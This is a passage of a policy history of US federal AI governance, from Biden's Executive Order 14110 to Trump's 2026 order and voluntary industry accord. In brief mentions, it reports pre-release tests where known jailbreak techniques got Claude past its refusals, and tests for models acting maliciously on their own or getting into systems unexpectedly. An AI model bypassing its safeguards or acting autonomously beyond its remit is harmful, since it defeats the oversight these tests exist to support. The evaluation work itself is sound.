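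The Institute for Law & AI calls the main public objections "legally dubious" but raises a stronger one. Earlier surveys under section 705 of the Defense Production Act recorded the state of an industry at one moment, while Biden's order required reports indefinitely. BIS had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected even to collecting this kind of industrial data in peacetime. A permanent reporting system is therefore more open to legal challenge than a single survey, which looks fairly safe.

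No court ruled on the order's legal authority. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that nobody had challenged the order when Trump rescinded it, but considers that authority too legally risky for future policy to depend on.

The argument resumed in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic provide its AI on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, writes that Biden's use of the Act makes it harder to claim that the law does not cover AI at all. But Biden used only its information-gathering powers, while Hegseth was probably threatening to use the much stronger power to compel companies to accept contracts. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, still think the information-gathering part of the law is a poor basis for governing frontier models,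 but they were writing about mandatory government vetting, which would demand far more of a company than the reports Biden required.

### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. It did not publish their names or their answers.

On 9 September, BIS proposed a permanent system. Its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls the January survey a pilot. The draft rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) two days later, would require companies to notify BIS every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. For example, a developer planning a large run for September would have to report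 it by 15 April. BIS would send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

| Threshold | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
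| Cluster computing power | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster network speed | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |

The higher network speed would have excluded some slower clusters. Dropping the location test would have brought in others, because a company could no longer avoid reporting by spreading a fast, connected cluster across several buildings. The draft also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as in the example above. Otherwise, a developer could have counted the pair as one and doubled the size of its model without reaching the threshold.

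BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, equivalent to about two and a half full-time jobs. Even if BIS greatly underestimated the hours, the paperwork would have been trivial for companies that could afford such clusters, which weakens Mehra's suggestion that compliance costs might be economically significant.

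BIS never finalized the rule and had not done so when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Public comments had closed on 11 October 2024, and a mid-November copy of AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, still lists the rule as a proposal. The pilot survey was the only mandatory collection of information from developers under section 4.2 that BIS publicly disclosed.

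### Rules for the government's own AI

The White House had much firmer authority over federal agencies. On 28 March 2024 OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, which required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum practices for AI that could affect people's safety or rights. The order had directed OMB to base those practices partly on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so several of the Blueprint's non-binding protections became requirements for the government.

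Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its likely effects, test it in realistic conditions and get an independent evaluation. Afterward it had to monitor the system and train the people operating it. If the system affected people's rights, the agency also had to look for discrimination, consult affected groups, tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them and give them a way to appeal to a human. An appendix, cited by the Center for American Progress (2024), lists purposes for which agencies had to presume that AI affected safety or rights. The list includes benefits decisions, so the rules covered one of the harms the Blueprint had described.

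Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. The chief AI officer could waive a required practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. This put a lot of trust in an official whose job also included promoting AI within the agency. The rules did not cover national security systems, which the order left to a separate memorandum.

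M-24-18, issued that September, dealt with buying AI. It told agencies to get enough information from vendors to carry out the minimum practices, control how vendors used government data and avoid depending on a single supplier. Its main requirements applied to solicitations from late March 2025, so none took effect under Biden.

### Open-weight models

Section 4.6 of the order asked for advice on open-weight models. These models help researchers and small companies, but users can remove the models' safeguards, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

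The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of Commerce, reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out restrictions later. It thought the relevant question was marginal risk, meaning how much danger an open-weight model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and be ready to act if the danger grew.

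This was a sensible reading of the evidence in 2024, but monitoring works only if the warning comes before a model is released, because restrictions imposed afterward could limit future models but do little about that one. NTIA's advice therefore depended on the government's ability to test models early, which the AI Safety Institute was largely responsible for building.

### Kelly and the AI Safety Institute

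The order does not mention the AI Safety Institute. Commerce set it up inside NIST, which the order had made responsible for guidance on testing. In February 2024, Commerce chose Kelly as the institute's first director. She had helped draft the order at the NEC and was now responsible for carrying out some of its most technical tasks. In July 2024, the institute published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. It published a second draft in January 2025 but did not finish the guidance before Biden left office.

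In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could not block a release. But its staff could examine models directly, whereas the reports to BIS contained only the results of a company's own tests.

The institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December. They tested both models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, as well as Claude's safeguards. In most of the safeguard tests, publicly known techniques got Claude to give answers it was supposed to refuse. In the cybersecurity tests, o1 solved several cryptography problems that none of the comparison models had solved. Anthropic and OpenAI were free to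 release their models despite these findings, and did. No federal agency had been set up to test models before release when Biden signed the order, but the institute had tested these two within ten months of Kelly's appointment.

### How much the agencies finished

On 29 January 2024 Reed convened the AI Council, and the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due within 90 days. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) divided the order into 150 requirements and checked this claim against public evidence. Its *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) found that 21 requirements had been due, and verified 11 as fully implemented and eight as in progress. It could not confirm the other two.

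Stanford HAI described this as a 90% success rate, but that figure includes partial progress, and only 52% of the requirements were verifiably complete. For example, a visa requirement counted as in progress because the State Department had started a pilot program for renewing visas inside the United States but had not shown that enough appointments would remain available for AI experts. The White House could still have been right, since some work was secret for good reason, including agencies' assessments of how AI might endanger critical infrastructure. The Transportation Department had less reason not to publish evidence that it had created a promised working group on AI, but Stanford HAI found only the White House's statement that it had.

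Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) covered 266 agencies, using information public by 20 October 2024. Of the 35 largest, 86% had published either a plan for complying with M-24-10 or a statement that they did not use AI. Only 12% of the agencies subject to a similar requirement in Trump's 2019 order had published plans. But just 80 of the 266 agencies had publicly named a chief AI officer, and 89% of those officers already had another main job, such as chief information officer.

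The plans often lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 25 said they had developed internal guidance on generative AI, but only nine explained how their safeguards worked. About two-thirds of agencies had not asked Congress for any money specifically for AI in the 2025 budget. Those that did requested an average of $270,000 for the chief AI officer's operations, except the Defense Department, which requested $435 million. Stanford HAI collected its data six weeks before the deadline for the minimum practices, so it could count officers and plans but not determine whether any risky system had become safer.

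Agencies made more progress in recruiting specialists. The order created a task force for this, and the government's personnel office let agencies hire AI staff without the usual competitive process. Buchanan's estimate of more than a thousand hires suggests a real change in capacity, but he was giving a rough figure from memory and had promoted the effort as an official. In early 2024 Stanford HAI could not establish the full scale of the hiring.

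## The security memorandum, diplomacy and the revocation, 2024 to 2026

Executive Order 14110 had called for a separate memorandum on AI in national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and military command, and Biden signed it on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, has three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe AI, use powerful AI for national security with safeguards, and build a stable international framework for governing AI.

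The memorandum's opening pages also made the scaling argument official, attributing recent progress to enormous concentrations of computing power and finding "little sign" that the forces behind that progress are weakening. The published rationale for the 2022 chip controls had left out most of this argument.

### Testing models and guarding weights

The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. Within 180 days, and "subject to private sector cooperation", the institute had to try to test at least two frontier models before release. It would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious behavior autonomously, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The Energy Department was responsible for nuclear risks, and the National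 Security Agency (NSA) for classified cyber tests. If a model seemed seriously dangerous, the institute would give its developer the findings and any recommended fixes, but it could not stop the release.

The memorandum classed model weights as "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make a model's abilities much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use. Intelligence agencies had to list the most plausible ways foreign actors could compromise the AI supply chain, and the committee that screens foreign investment had to consider whether a deal would expose such artifacts. The memorandum offered companies help but set no security standard for them to meet. Sullivan said it made threats to the AI sector a top-tier intelligence priority. However, the public text only orders a review of intelligence priorities, with recommendations due in 90 days, though a classified annex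 may have gone further.

Only two of the memorandum's dated tasks, setting up a working group on procurement and a coordination group of chief AI officers, fell due while Biden was president. The next deadlines came on 22 January 2025, two days after he left office, which left the remaining tasks largely to the next administration.

### What the framework prohibited

A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), regulated how agencies used AI in these systems. They could not use it to:

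- target or track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or unlawfully suppress speech or access to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of race, sex, religion, disability or similar characteristics
- infer someone's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason
- infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
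- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI without a clear warning
- remove a human from actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Some of these prohibitions added little. The ban on using AI to "unlawfully" discriminate covered conduct that was already illegal, and the rule on casualty estimates set conditions for using AI but did not forbid it. The limits on immigration decisions and nuclear weapons were firmer. An existing Pentagon directive continued to govern autonomous weapons.

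The framework allowed other sensitive uses, such as real-time biometric tracking for military action, if agencies first assessed the risks, tested the system in realistic conditions and arranged human oversight. Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to start following these practices. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that this left security agencies largely to police themselves. The framework required an independent review of each high-impact system, but only "to the extent practicable", and the reviewer could be the agency's own chief AI officer.

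### Sullivan's case for speed

In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, delivered at the National Defense University on the day Biden signed the memorandum, Sullivan (2024) said AI differed from earlier technologies because it was advancing extremely fast, experts disagreed profoundly about what would come next, and private companies were leading its development. Some of the people he consulted expected AI to transform the world within the decade, while others thought progress had slowed or soon would. He did not mention AGI or choose between these views, and said his job was to prepare for the whole range of possibilities.

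He argued that the United States had the best AI companies but could still fall behind if rivals put AI to military use faster. He compared this to a sports team that is better than its opponents but loses because it never plays. He said safeguards would speed up adoption, because officials are slow to use a system they do not trust. He added that early railroads ran faster once they had safety standards.

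The railroad comparison works for reliability, since a commander has good reason to want proof that a targeting system works. It is weaker for civil liberties, because a surveillance system can work exactly as its operators intend and still violate people's rights, and banning it does slow the agency down. Sullivan's argument therefore supports the framework's testing requirements better than its prohibitions.

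### Diplomacy in 2024

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had sponsored. The non-binding resolution called for safe and trustworthy AI and wider access to the technology. Sullivan pointed out that it passed unanimously and that China was a co-sponsor.

In November 2023, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on AI risk. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chhabra, one of the NSC staff behind the chip controls, helped lead the American side. Sullivan called the meeting "candid and constructive", but it produced no joint statement. On 16 November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader gave up anything he was known to want, and there was no way to verify the promise, but it was the clearest result of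 the dialogue. It also matched the rule that Biden's framework had set three weeks earlier.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. Its ten founding members (nine countries and the European Union) agreed on a joint mission. They announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content and presented results from their first joint model test, of Meta's Llama 3.1. By then Trump had won the presidential election, so the American hosts could not promise that their institute would continue.

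### Data centers and Biden's last warnings

On 14 January 2025 Biden signed Executive Order 14141, on AI infrastructure. It required the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three federal sites that companies could lease for very large data centers. The companies would pay for construction and supply enough new clean power to match the data centers' use. Biden wanted the centers running by the end of 2027.

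Brainard's NEC had helped lead a White House task force on data centers since September 2024, and the order included the NEC's economic arguments. One was that building data centers in the United States would keep investment and jobs there and avoid dependence on foreign infrastructure. Another was that making companies pay for their own power would protect households from higher electricity bills. The order was also supposed to benefit smaller developers as well as large ones. Nobody had yet shown that companies could find enough clean power on Biden's schedule. The October memorandum had also asked Brainard for a study of the sources of American AI companies' advantage, covering chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power and electricity. The study was due three months after she left office.

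Biden's tone had grown more serious since the laptop demonstration of 2023. At the UN on 24 September 2024 he warned of deepfakes, disinformation, new pathogens and bioweapons, and said there might be no greater test of leadership than how countries dealt with AI. He also worried that dictators would use it to tighten their control. In his farewell address on 15 January 2025 he called AI perhaps the most consequential technology of all time, and said that it needed safeguards and that America, not China, had to lead its development. He also warned of a "tech-industrial complex", a concentration of wealth and power in technology companies. His administration had relied on several of those companies to test their own models and keep voluntary promises.

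### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which canceled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda and gave no reason specific to AI. Executive Order 14179, issued three days later, required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI.

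| Biden's measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Reports from AI developers | Ended with the order; BIS never finalized its draft rule |
| OMB memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18 | OMB replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22 on 3 April 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| Infrastructure order | Trump revoked it in July 2025 |
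| National security memorandum | Trump rescinded and replaced it on 5 June 2026 |
| Voluntary commitments | Nobody formally withdrew them |

Despite the revocation, the new OMB memoranda still required agencies to have chief AI officers, assess and test high-impact systems before using them, and let people appeal decisions. OMB dropped the separate duty to look for algorithmic discrimination and gave agencies another year to comply. Biden's purchasing rules had applied to new solicitations for less than two weeks when OMB replaced them.

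The renamed institute also kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the renaming as a break with regulation. A voluntary testing body was easier for the new administration to keep than a mandatory reporting system.

The companies' 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulations replaced them, and Congress has passed none. In March 2025, when no one in the government was checking whether companies kept the commitments, Anthropic removed a reference to them from its website, then said it still stood by them.

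### How the security memorandum ended

NSM-25 remained in force for more than 16 months after the order that called for it was revoked. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded it along with its "associated guidance", which would include the framework. The new memorandum directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. It also directs them to ensure that no company can disable or alter a system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policies. Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic a few months earlier probably influenced those provisions.

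The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justified the change by accusing NSM-25 of imposing "ideological mandates" and creating dependence on single vendors. The first charge presumably refers to the memorandum's provisions on bias and civil rights, which were prominent. The second is hard to reconcile with the text, in which Biden asked for purchasing rules that would give the government access to a wide range of AI systems and help inexperienced companies compete.

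Civil liberties groups thought the replacement was too vague. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* argues that it promises to respect constitutional rights but gives agencies little idea how. The new memorandum's public text forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders responsible for how their people use AI, but it has no list of prohibited uses and does not mention nuclear weapons. Congress endorsed human control of nuclear weapons in the defense law of December 2024, and the new memorandum has a classified annex of its own, so the omission does not mean that the government has abandoned that principle. The memorandum also called for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, so some of the old practices could return.

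### Foundations or a plan

Buchanan spoke more openly about AGI after leaving the White House. On *The Ezra Klein Show* in March 2025, he said he did not love the term, but systems much like AGI were probably coming soon, quite possibly during Trump's presidency. He expected these systems to have major economic, military and intelligence uses, and thought it essential that the United States develop them before China did. He said his team had laid foundations that its successors could build on.

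Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, argued that if officials really expected machines that could do most mental work within a few years, they should have gone beyond foundations and made a plan, especially for people who might lose their jobs. Buchanan's best defense is that the White House could not have carried out such a plan alone. An executive order can commission studies of the labor market, but only Congress can pay for large new unemployment or retraining programs. This explains why the administration did not act, but not why it never published a proposal for Congress. Sullivan's uncertainty is a better excuse, because he was advising a president who had to prepare for slow progress as well as fast.

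Other critics thought Biden had done too much. Trump's officials said that he had buried developers in bureaucracy, and many venture capitalists agreed. The evidence that the order overburdened companies is weak. It did not require anyone to get a license, and BIS expected at most 15 companies to report under its proposed rule. The more serious worry was that the requirements could expand. Commerce could change the reporting thresholds without asking Congress, and a small company had no guarantee that a rule meant for the largest companies would not later apply to it. Agencies had a better case for complaining about the workload, since most of their chief AI officers already had another full-time job.

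Critics who found the policy too weak could point out that the order allowed a developer to report a dangerous test result and still release the model. Defenders usually reply, correctly, that Biden had no power to require licenses and that a court might have struck down even the reporting requirement. But the White House could have drafted a bill with binding safety standards, and it mostly left that work to the Senate.

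### The 2026 measures compared

By the summer of 2026 Trump had moved some way toward a policy he had condemned. His Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a voluntary system for the government to examine powerful models early. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, described the order and the security memorandum as a turn to a "more cautious, custodial stance". On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with Trump called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed Biden's commitments in July 2023, did not sign it.

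| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation on developers | Mandatory reports | Voluntary access | Voluntary promises |
| Models or companies covered | Models above a compute threshold | Models with advanced cyber abilities | Six signatories |
| What outsiders see | The company's own test results and security measures | The model itself | Whatever the company's auditor examines |
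| Government power to block a release | None | None | None |

Trump's June order uses a classified test of cyber abilities, and the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This arrangement is closer to the AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements than to Biden's reporting requirement, because officials can examine the model directly.

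Testing for ability also fixes a weakness in the compute threshold. Biden's reporting rule would not have covered a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it were outstanding at hacking, whereas Trump's test could identify it. However, the June order does not cover a very large model that is mediocre at hacking but good at designing pathogens, which Biden's rule would have covered. The order also does not address discrimination, jobs or privacy.

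Because the test is classified, outsiders cannot judge how high the NSA has set the threshold. On 9 September, more than a month after the framework for developers was due, a coalition was still asking Trump to make it public, in a letter published by the AI policy advocacy group ARI (2026). Biden's threshold was crude, but it was public, and developers could work out in advance whether a model would cross it.

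Critics of the June order made much the same complaint others had made about Biden's. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but should have been mandatory. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes compulsory licensing. In Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), published while the plan was still taking shape, Mike Masnick accused the administration of scrapping useful structures and then rebuilding them badly. His criticism applies better to the reporting system, which was lost, than to the testing institute, which survived under a new name.

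The accord resembles Biden's commitments more closely. Its supporters called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. It has four layers, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

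The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after a meeting between the six companies and Trump's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

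The controls are meant to keep models from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House, quoted in a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This addresses a model acting on its own more directly than anything in the 2023 commitments. The outside auditor is another improvement. Wang and colleagues could score companies only on what they had chosen to publish, whereas an auditor can examine evidence that a company has good reason to keep secret, such as how it protects its model weights. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the announced deadlines requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.
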